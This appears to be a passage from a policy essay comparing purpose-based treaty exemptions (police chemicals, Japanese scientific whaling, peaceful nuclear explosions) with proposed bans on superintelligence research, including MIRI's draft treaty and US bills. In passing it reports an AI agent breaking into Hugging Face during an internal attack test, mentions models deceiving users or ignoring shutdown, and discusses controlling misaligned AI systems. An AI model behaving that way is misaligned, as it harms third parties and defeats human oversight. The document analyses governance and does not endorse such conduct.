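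The hospital example is weak, because the decision does not affect medical uses and its sentence on devices applies only to those designed to cause harm. The complaint about the missing list would apply equally to the treaty's own definition of a chemical weapon. Shulgin's point about trade is more reasonable. An exporter selling an anaesthetic in bulk might now have to ask a police ministry how it plans to use the drug, although the duty to restrict toxic chemicals to permitted purposes already implied this.

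The opponents had a better argument about procedure. In Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), China, Iran, Russia and Syria argued that the decision changed the parties' obligations and was therefore an amendment. An amendment under Article XV fails if even one party votes against it, so any of the ten opponents could have blocked it. The four governments called the decision *ultra vires* (beyond the powers of the body that took it) and denied that it had any legal effect. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained over a similar procedural concern but said it did not oppose the aim. China had already asked for more discussion and a broad consensus in October 2020 (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2020).

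A 2024 paper circulated by the OPCW argues, as the sponsors did, that the decision clarified the treaty and prohibited nothing new. The treaty's text supports this view well, since Article II has always required that the types of chemical fit the purpose. The same paper quotes Russia's 2018 position that the treaty did not regulate aerosolised use of these chemicals by police at all, which is hard to reconcile with Article II. But the four governments also cited the general purpose criterion, as proof that each state may choose its own methods of law enforcement. Both sides accepted the criterion but disagreed about who could interpret it.

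The vote created no new inspections. Fentanyl and most similar drugs are still not on any Schedule, so nobody has to declare stocks of them, and a government that rejects the decision can continue its research in private.

### Whaling for science

Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling has an exemption that lets a government give its nationals a special permit to kill whales for scientific research, as InforMEA's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) outlines. The government can set whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit". The article also requires the permit holder to process the whales as far as practicable, so selling the meat does not in itself show that the research is a pretence.

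The exemption mattered little until the treaty's commission voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling. Japan objected to the halt, then accepted it, and started a research programme in the Antarctic in the 1987–88 season. Under that programme, it killed more than 6,700 minke whales, a fairly small and abundant species, over 18 years. In 2005 it began a larger programme, JARPA II, under which it planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia sued in 2010, claiming that JARPA II was really commercial whaling.

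The International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) sets out a two-step test. The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether it killed whales "for purposes of" that research. They decided the second question by asking whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated aims.

The judges called this an objective test, so neither Japan's opinion of its programme nor its officials' private motives could settle the matter. A permit could still be valid if an official supported the research to keep whalers employed. But the judges held that "the research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme", so other motives could not justify killing more whales than the research required. Britain's 1969 draft of the biological treaty had a similar rule for mixed purposes.

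### What the judges compared

JARPA II passed the first step. Australia's expert witness had proposed a strict definition of scientific research that required testable hypotheses and peer review, but the judges did not adopt it or write one of their own. They accepted that the programme was broadly scientific, and that some of its data, such as the contents of whales' stomachs, could come only from dead animals.

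At the second step, the judges looked at whether Japan needed to kill so many whales. The whaling commission had repeatedly asked governments to consider other methods, such as taking small skin samples or fitting satellite tags. The judges found no sign that Japan had studied whether such methods could reduce the catch, when it planned JARPA II or later.

The new programme had much in common with the earlier one, but its planned catch of minke whales was roughly double. Japan explained the increase by citing new aims, especially studying competition between whale species. But the sample sizes for fin and humpback whales were too small to measure all the trends the plan described. The planners also allowed 12 years to detect changes in those two species but only six for minkes. A shorter period requires more animals a year, so this raised the minke catch. Japan's own expert witness, the Norwegian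 scientist Lars Walløe, conceded that its scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly.

The catches then fell far short of the plan. Japan killed 853 minkes in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, with an average of about 450 a season. It killed 18 fin whales in all and no humpbacks. Some of the shortfall was beyond Japan's control, since activists obstructed the fleet and the factory ship had a fire. But the ship also couldn't haul the largest whales aboard, and Japan chose to leave the humpbacks alone for political reasons. With so few fin whales and no humpbacks, it could hardly study competition among the three species, yet it left its aims and targets unchanged.

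Japan replied that it could still get useful results from a smaller catch over a longer period. This argument perhaps damaged Japan's own case more than any other it made, because if a few hundred whales were enough, it had no scientific reason to plan for 850.

The programme also produced little scientific output. JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers from it. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's stated aims. Japan also cited conference presentations and reports to the commission's scientists. The programme had no end date, and the judges saw little cooperation with other researchers.

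Some direct evidence pointed to another motive. In 2012 the head of Japan's fisheries agency had told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which people prized as sashimi. The judges mentioned this, but they could reach their conclusion without it by comparing the plan's aims with its numbers and results.

### The ruling and the dissents

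The judges ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 on 31 March 2014. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* quotes their conclusion that the programme's activities "can broadly be characterized as scientific research", but that the evidence did not show that its design and implementation were reasonable. They ordered Japan to revoke its permits for JARPA II and grant no more. As with the general purpose criterion, any activity outside the exemption fell under the ban, so the judges did not have to prove that the whaling was commercial.

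Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented. Hisashi Owada, the Japanese judge, argued that the majority had added a test of reasonableness that Article VIII does not contain. He thought the article left such decisions to the government granting the permit, and that the judges should have presumed its good faith unless Australia proved otherwise. Mohamed Bennouna objected that weaknesses in a research programme do not turn it into commercial whaling.

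The words "thinks fit" support Owada, at least on the number of whales. But if the government's opinion also settled the purpose, any whaler whose government was willing to call the hunt research could claim the exemption. Bennouna's objection is more troubling, because honest scientists also miss their targets, publish late and explain their samples badly, so a sincere but incompetent programme could fail the test. The majority would presumably have accepted that result, since a badly designed study still kills whales. A scientist whose failed project harms nobody would have more reason to object to such a test.

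### Japan's response

Japan obeyed the judgment and killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It then published a new plan to kill 333 minkes a year for 12 years. The plan included no fin or humpback whales and discussed other methods more fully. The whaling commission's expert panel found that Japan had still not demonstrated a need to kill the whales, but the fleet sailed in December 2015 and killed 333 minkes that season.

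That October, Japan had told the United Nations that it no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction in disputes over living marine resources, which made another lawsuit like Australia's very unlikely. No court ever examined the new plan. It may have been better science, or it may have been the old programme redesigned to pass the court's test, since a government can learn from a published test exactly what its next plan should contain.

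In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention. It ended its Antarctic hunts and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters on 1 July 2019. Australia therefore got most of what it wanted, though Japan was now outside the treaty and no longer needed a scientific purpose to hunt whales.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s many engineers expected nuclear explosives to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. The United States set off 27 explosions for such purposes between 1961 and 1973. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 by 1988, and in 1966 it used one to seal a burning gas well in Uzbekistan.

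The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits nuclear weapons to the countries that already had them, had to address these hopes. The other parties gave up nuclear weapons and all other "nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. In return, Article V promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, under international observation and at a price that excluded the cost of research. If a country wanted a canal, a nuclear power would bring the device and set it off. Non-nuclear countries could thus benefit from a device without possessing it, so nobody would have to judge their reasons for wanting one. No country ever received an explosion under Article V.

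India refused to join the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it set off a device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries that the use would be peaceful, and it argued that a peaceful explosion kept that promise. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would not accept this argument, and after the test it ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

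A types-and-quantities test would have been useless at Pokhran, since an engineering experiment and a weapons test could each use one device with a few kilograms of plutonium. The reasonableness test from the whaling case would probably not have helped either. Indian scientists could have written a sensible plan to study how an explosion fractures rock, followed it exactly and published the results, and they would still have learned that their bomb worked. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb and the test not all that peaceful. India openly tested weapons the next year.

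The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved this problem for their own programmes. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. That left a loophole, because either side could have called a larger test a peaceful explosion. A second treaty, in 1976, therefore set the same limit for each individual peaceful explosion. Neither country had to establish why the other had set one off, since calling an explosion peaceful no longer allowed it to be larger.

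### Removing the exemption

When negotiators drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the mid-1990s, China wanted to exempt peaceful explosions. Most other governments objected that designers could learn something of military value from any nuclear explosion, and that no observer could prevent this. China gave way in June 1996, and Article I of the treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

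The negotiators did not rule out peaceful explosions permanently. Under the article on review conferences, a party may ask the others to consider allowing them underground once the treaty has been in force for ten years. The parties would have to agree by consensus, and then draft an amendment that precluded any military benefit. China could tell its engineers that such explosions might one day be allowed, but it is hard to imagine one that would meet the condition.

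The total ban makes checking much simpler. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles in the atmosphere. This network picked up all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. A seismologist has to work out whether a tremor was an earthquake or a nuclear explosion, which is sometimes difficult, but does not have to work out what the explosion was for.

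The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and the United States has accused Russia of experiments that release a tiny nuclear yield. The treaty is also not in force, because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology must ratify it first, and India, one of the 44, has not signed it. These disputes are about how large a release of energy counts as an explosion and which countries are bound, so a claim of peaceful intent would not help any country's case.

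### What each solution needed

The 2021 decision on police chemicals needed less agreement than an amendment would have. Its sponsors could build on the treaty's requirement that the type of chemical fit the purpose, and on a scientific board's earlier description of the danger. Because states adopted the decision without consensus, some of the governments most likely to want such chemicals claim that it does not bind them.

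Australia needed a court that could hear the case and evidence that the court could examine. The whaling treaty requires governments to send proposed permits to the commission for scientific review, so the judges had a written plan with its aims and sample sizes. They also had reports of the catches and could question experts from both sides. They could not have made the same comparison for the Moscow gas, whose formula was secret, or for the American biodefence projects before reporters uncovered them. Even so, the case took almost four years, during which the hunts continued, and Japan could afterwards withdraw its consent to another such case.

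The test ban required governments to give up the benefits of peaceful explosions, which were small by 1996. The United States had closed its programme in the 1970s, partly because customers did not want radioactive gas, and the Soviet Union had stopped in 1988. The ban did not affect power stations or medical isotopes because they do not involve explosions. A total ban on fentanyl would mean giving up far more, since hospitals use it every day. The chemical treaty's members therefore prohibited one way of delivering it for one purpose.

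## How current proposals define banned AI research

Most people who want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, do not want to ban medical software or self-driving cars, so they face the same kind of drafting problem as the governments that restricted fentanyl. The fullest attempt to solve it is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research organisation. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit both the computing used to train AI and the research that makes AI more capable.

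Officials applying this draft would mostly count computing operations and estimate what a line of research could lead to, and would rarely have to judge a researcher's motives.

### The training limits

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. The draft measures a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual calculations this takes. Article IV sorts training runs by size:

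- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance and give officials access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

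Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025, and their developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The draft lets people keep using these models but forbids training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in roughly a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. A secret laboratory with the same chips would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted maximum.

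Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, much as virologists complain that they can't know a new pathogen's properties before making it. The proposal instead limits the computing used in training, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check the estimate.

Under the draft's definitions, work that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The holder of a suspiciously large chemical stock can at least try to explain it, but the AI draft's definition does not provide for an explanation. A team that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a weather model without permission would be treated like a team trying to build a superintelligence.

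### Why the draft restricts research as well

A cap on computing becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which would not need permission, could match today's 10²⁴ after a little over four years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven in a single step. A future approach might need far less computing than current methods, and counting chips would then be of little help.

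Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary for these reasons. Article VIII covers "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing needed;
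- methods for spreading training across scattered computers, which would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and methods optimised to evade the training limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal and even "encouraged", provided that it doesn't advance general abilities.

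This definition is based on the effects of research, whatever the researcher intended. A scientist who improves a training method to make models more honest comes under the first item if the method would also make them much more capable. The definition is difficult to apply because the article attaches no numbers to "significantly" and "dramatically". A method that saves 10 per cent of the computing is worth about five weeks of progress at the historical rate, which does not seem dramatic. But ten such methods used together would save about 65 per cent, or nearly a year's progress. Officials who judged each method separately could approve all ten and still lose much of what the ban was meant to protect.

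A Research Controls division within the coalition's technical body would class research that falls under the article as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Prohibited research must stop, and states may not fund, teach or publish it. The article doesn't assign any of the four kinds of research to either class.

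### The version published with the book

An earlier version of the treaty accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. That version's research clause, Article VIII, is much broader. It covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would increase "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The 10 per cent saving would clearly fall under it, as would many improvements that nobody would call a step towards superintelligence, such as a cheaper way of running a customer-service chatbot.

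The earlier clause also restricts training methods optimised for consumer hardware, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It has no exemption for particular applications. The later draft is a clear improvement here, but it requires officials to forecast how far each project would advance AI. Under the earlier clause, they would have had to show only that the project improved something.

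The later draft is stricter on training. Both drafts set the same two FLOP limits, but under Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, a developer whose government reported a training run between those limits could normally proceed if the treaty's agency had not responded within 30 days, a period the agency could extend. The later draft instead requires written approval from both inspectors.

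### Room for alignment research

Neither version of Article VIII mentions alignment research, which seems odd at first because the institute's plan for ending the halt depends on it. Scher and colleagues list an alignment field with a multi-year record of solving its problems as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

Much of the field's work would still be legal. Researchers could question existing models to learn when they deceive users, since this involves no training. They could examine which parts of a model produce a given answer. They could also train small models without approval, as long as the experiment didn't count as restricted research. The training limits and the research restrictions are separate rules, and a project has to satisfy both.

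A researcher who wants to change how large models learn is in a worse position. Suppose she has invented a training technique that she hopes will make models more honest, and wants to apply it to an existing model using 5 × 10²² FLOP. Her government must report the run and the inspectors must approve it. The technique must also be on the Whitelist, but it won't be, because it is new. She could test it on a smaller scale first, but a technique that works on small models may fail on large ones. If it also made models much more capable, Article VIII would apply even to the small tests.

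Under Article IV, the technical body may authorise "specific carveouts" from the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption that officials will approve a smaller one. The earlier version gave the same examples but required a two-thirds vote of its executive council, whereas the later draft lets a single council member veto a carve-out.

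"Safety evaluations" is also a narrower term than alignment research. It naturally covers testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon, but it may not cover developing a new way to make the model refuse. In both versions the exceptions are in the article on training, so they do not by themselves permit anything that Article VIII prohibits.

The restrictions might be hardest on researchers who distrust machine learning altogether. Scher and colleagues argue that current methods tend to produce AI that nobody understands and that doesn't share human interests. A researcher who agreed might want to look for a more transparent kind of AI. The earlier version would have restricted that search outright, while the later one restricts it only if it would advance towards superintelligence. A transparent method that worked well would probably meet that condition.

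### Using AI to do the alignment research

A common argument for a shorter pause is that AI systems could soon do alignment research. OpenAI once had a team devoted to this goal, and it is a focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

Scher and colleagues give two reasons to doubt the plan to use AI systems as researchers. First, the early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous if misaligned. Second, the AI systems would have to be either aligned already or able to do useful work under guard despite being misaligned. They consider each of these unlikely on its face, and think it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either.

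They deliberately keep this part short and refer readers to longer debates elsewhere, so it states their position without fully defending it. Somebody who thinks humans can check an AI system's research much more easily than they can do the research themselves will not be persuaded. The first reason still matters for any ban that exempts alignment research by its purpose. If automated alignment research counted as a permitted purpose, a company could say, perhaps sincerely, that it needed a more capable model to do it, and the exemption would then permit the development that the ban was supposed to stop.

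The draft does not ban the use of existing models for alignment research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They accept that more capable models would make it necessary to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive monitoring.

### A committee with a movable boundary

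The Research Controls division may interpret and change the categories of restricted research. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change what is restricted immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, approves it.

Officials can move the AI draft's boundary much faster than the chemical treaty's Schedules can be amended, which took more than two years after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury. That treaty's general definition covered Novichok in the meantime. The AI draft has no such definition, so officials need to be able to move its boundary quickly.

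But it also means a committee would decide which research is banned, and could ban a project that was legal when it began. A scientist could ask for a ruling before starting, because the division must answer researchers' questions, but the article does not guarantee that the ruling will last. She would be in a similar position to the virologists who in 2025 had to guess whether their grants covered "dangerous" research, except that she would be dealing with an international body as well as her own government.

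Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by pointing to nuclear secrecy. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it, unless officials decided to release it. This "born secret" rule requires an office that can decide everyday cases. The National Nuclear Security Administration now does this for nuclear weapons, and the Research Controls division would do it for AI. Scher and colleagues also point out that each council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

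The precedent shows that a government can run such a system, but its legality remains unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the secrecy rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on teaching and publishing AI methods would raise the same question for more people, including university lecturers.

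The veto protects the American and Chinese governments better than it protects scientists. China could veto an exemption for an American safety laboratory because it distrusted the laboratory or wanted something in return. Even if both countries knew that a boundary was badly drawn, it could stay in place if they disagreed about how to redraw it.

### What the draft takes from the weapons conventions

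Scher and colleagues borrow heavily from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They model their challenge inspections on the convention's, and cite its declarations of former weapons plants and the American law that applied the treaty to private companies. Their proposal would require countries to register large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Its tiers for training runs also resemble the convention's declaration thresholds.

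Challenge inspections under the AI draft would be easier to block than the OPCW's, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council object. The draft lists approving inspections as one of its own council's tasks and requires consensus for the council's "proactive" decisions, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself.

The draft leaves out the general purpose criterion, so its training limits apply regardless of what a model is for. Alignment research would be the nearest AI equivalent of the protective work that the chemical treaty permits, but a laboratory that exceeds the limits to do this research has to ask for a carve-out, which either government can refuse. Scher and colleagues explain that numerical caps are common in treaties because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and they cite the 1974 limit on the size of nuclear tests.

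The research restrictions have no counterpart in either weapons convention. Governments would check compliance with them partly by interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers.

### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

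Sanders and Casar's proposed ban depends on what a system can do. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that can disempower humanity. Their press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

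The difference could decide whether existing products are legal. A chatbot that writes, translates and programs as well as an average person arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, but does not exceed it in most domains. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint in its headline, and the summary's wording gives it some support. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. Regulators would therefore have much of the discretion that the institute's draft gives to its Research Controls division.

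The summary mentions no exemption for safety research. A laboratory that built a superintelligence only to learn how to control it would still break the ban. However, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command, so at least some safety work would continue.

The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders plans to revive it when a new Congress meets in January.

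Representative Ro Khanna of California supports that bill and has planned his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The ban would cover systems that could improve themselves and change their own objectives "without human input", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Developers who disable safeguards or "knowingly" deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

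In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna describes the target as "AI that can train itself" and says that nobody can build it yet. The scope of a ban based on this definition would depend largely on how much human input it takes for a system not to count as training itself. If one engineer approved each step of an otherwise automated process, a company could claim that the process was exempt because a human was involved. A strict reading would cover that process, but it would also stop an AI system from training a safer version of itself, which is one form that automated alignment research could take.

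Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a ban but would slow the same process down. On 30 November he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Under that description, a company could presumably use the model for alignment research during the wait if the work was not part of building a successor, but someone would have to decide which experiments qualified.

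Three further bills would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the strongest of these to be the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. It would let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them. The centre could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

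The MONITOR Act would require a company to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for safety research in any of the three proposals they discuss. Under a rule about release, a laboratory that never releases its experimental models might have less need for such an exemption.

| Proposal | What brings AI work under the rule | Type of definition | Safety research |
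|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's draft treaty | Training above a set number of FLOP; research that would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification | Quantity and effect | Possible carve-outs from the training limits for safety evaluations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system with broad human-level abilities, or one able to disempower humanity | Capability | No exemption in the sponsors' summary |
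| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | AI that improves itself without human input | Capability and activity | No exemption reported |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Failing safety standards; growing too fast; too little human oversight | Capability, quantity and activity | No exemption reported |
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Activity | No exemption reported |
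| FRONTIER Act | A model that the regulator considers dangerous | Expected effect | No exemption reported |

The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, contains an exception for safety testing, although it regulates accidents and shutdowns rather than research. It would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

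The exception makes sense for most tests, since a company that provokes a model into misbehaving in a sealed environment has no emergency to report. But Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach began during an internal test of how well the models could carry out attacks. Such tests are a normal part of safety work, but this one led to a real break-in. Because the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model, the bill might not have covered it.

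## A purpose-based clause for AI research, drafted and tested

A clause based on the general purpose criterion would permit alignment research in the definition of banned AI research itself, instead of in separate exceptions. The clause below is an illustration modelled on the two weapons conventions, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

> 1. Each party shall prohibit research on general-purpose AI, except research intended for a protective purpose, as long as the types and scale of the research are consistent with that purpose.
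> 2. The protective purposes are:
>    - finding out whether and why AI systems act against the intentions of their developers or users;
>    - developing ways to make AI systems follow those intentions reliably;
>    - protecting people and computer systems against AI systems that do not reliably follow those intentions.
> 3. "Types" means the models, data and training methods that a project uses. "Scale" means the size and number of its models and the computing power it uses to train and run them.

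General-purpose AI means systems that can handle many kinds of task, so the ban would not cover a program that only reads X-rays. The list of purposes omits the weapons conventions' phrase "other peaceful purposes". Most AI companies want to sell useful software, which is a peaceful purpose, so including the phrase would exempt nearly everything they do.

The types-and-scale test works like the calculation for the antidote trial. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a laboratory wants to know whether a training method stops a small model from flattering its users. It trains 20 versions for half an hour each on one chip, which takes 10 chip-hours. Failed runs and repeats might raise that to 100. If the laboratory has booked 1,000 chips for a month, or 720,000 chip-hours, its director has to name another experiment that needs the rest.

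An official can only make this comparison if the laboratory has written down what it plans to do. Bijl and colleagues similarly suggest grading biology laboratories on their technical risks, management, care and openness, and treating a missing risk assessment or an unexplained stock of samples as a warning. An AI laboratory could likewise have to state which fault it is studying and why it needs a model of a given size.

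### Six test projects

The table applies four tests to six projects. Under the stated-purpose test, officials accept the purpose the researchers give. Under the types-and-scale test, they compare the project's models and computing with what that purpose requires. The reasonableness test, taken from the whaling judgment, requires that the project's design fit its aims and that those aims alone justify its size. The effect-based rule follows the first item in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and prohibits work that reviewers expect to make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train.

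| Project | Stated purpose | Types and scale | Reasonableness | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability work on an existing model | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if the plan explains the choice of model | Usually permitted |
| Training from human feedback | Permitted | Permitted for a small test, doubtful for a product | Permitted if there is an open research question | Doubtful |
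| A small model trained to misbehave so that the fault can be studied | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if experiments on the fault follow | Permitted |
| A more efficient training method, to make safety experiments cheaper | Permitted | Permitted, since small runs are enough to test it | Prohibited unless the planned experiments justify the cost | Prohibited if the saving is large |
| A frontier-scale model trained "to study its alignment" | Permitted | Permitted if only a model of that size has the problem | Probably prohibited | Prohibited |
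| AI agents set to do alignment research | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted if they work towards alignment goals | Permitted for the fixes, doubtful for the agents |

All six projects pass the stated-purpose test, so it is useless alone. The other tests give different answers for different reasons.

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. It is the easiest case because it needs no new model and few chips, but it could still help developers by accident. If researchers found that a third of a model's parts did nothing useful, companies could build cheaper models without those parts. Nobody could have forecast this finding, so a rule about expected results would not have stopped the work.

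The misbehaving model resembles the American plan to make vaccine-resistant anthrax, because researchers who want to test a cure for lying need a model that lies. The type of model therefore looks suspicious, but its small scale is reassuring. A drafter who bases a rule on effects instead of purposes still has to choose which effects to ban. The effect-based rule permits the project because teaching a model to lie does not make it more capable. A rule copied from the American gain-of-function policy, which lists dangerous properties, might prohibit the project because it tries to produce such a property.

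The efficient training method is harder to judge by purpose because the researchers may be sincere. Suppose their laboratory spends $1 million a year on safety experiments and the new method would halve that cost. If the method costs $5 million to develop, the laboratory needs ten years to recover the money, so its own safety work does not justify the project. The laboratory could answer that fifty other safety laboratories would also use the method. Their combined savings would justify the expense, but only if the laboratory distributed a method that any developer could use to train more powerful models. The effect-based rule would not require officials to examine the laboratory's accounts.

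The company that wants to train a frontier-scale model may also have a good scientific argument, since some faults may appear only in large models. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, gives an example in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had expected some follow-up alignment techniques to start working on fairly small language models, but he was off by about two orders of magnitude.

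If the company is right, the types-and-scale test fails. Unlike an antidote trial, the protective purpose here needs the full dangerous amount.

The reasonableness test gives officials more to examine. They could ask why the company can't use an existing model, what experiments it has planned, and how many people will carry them out. A company that had never considered a smaller model would be much like Japan, which had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales. Selling access to the model would not decide the question by itself, just as selling whale meat did not. But a company with a careful plan could pass, and its model would be just as dangerous as if the plan had been a pretence.

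### How human feedback became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, used the method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down exactly.

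In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to answers from the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with the same method, that November, and other companies soon used human feedback in their own products.

The 2017 experiment would have passed all four tests. Its purpose was protective and its scale was tiny, and a reviewer could have prohibited it for its effects only by predicting the chatbot industry five years ahead. By 2022 the purposes were mixed, because the illustrative clause permits work on making systems follow a user's intentions, and customers pay for systems that do.

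People disagree about how much the method sped up AI. In 2023, a critic commenting on Christiano's essay estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as roughly $10 billion of extra investment, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that others would have adopted the method anyway. He thought better underlying models mattered much more.

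The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that the alternatives to human feedback were inadequate. The chatbot behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". However, he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

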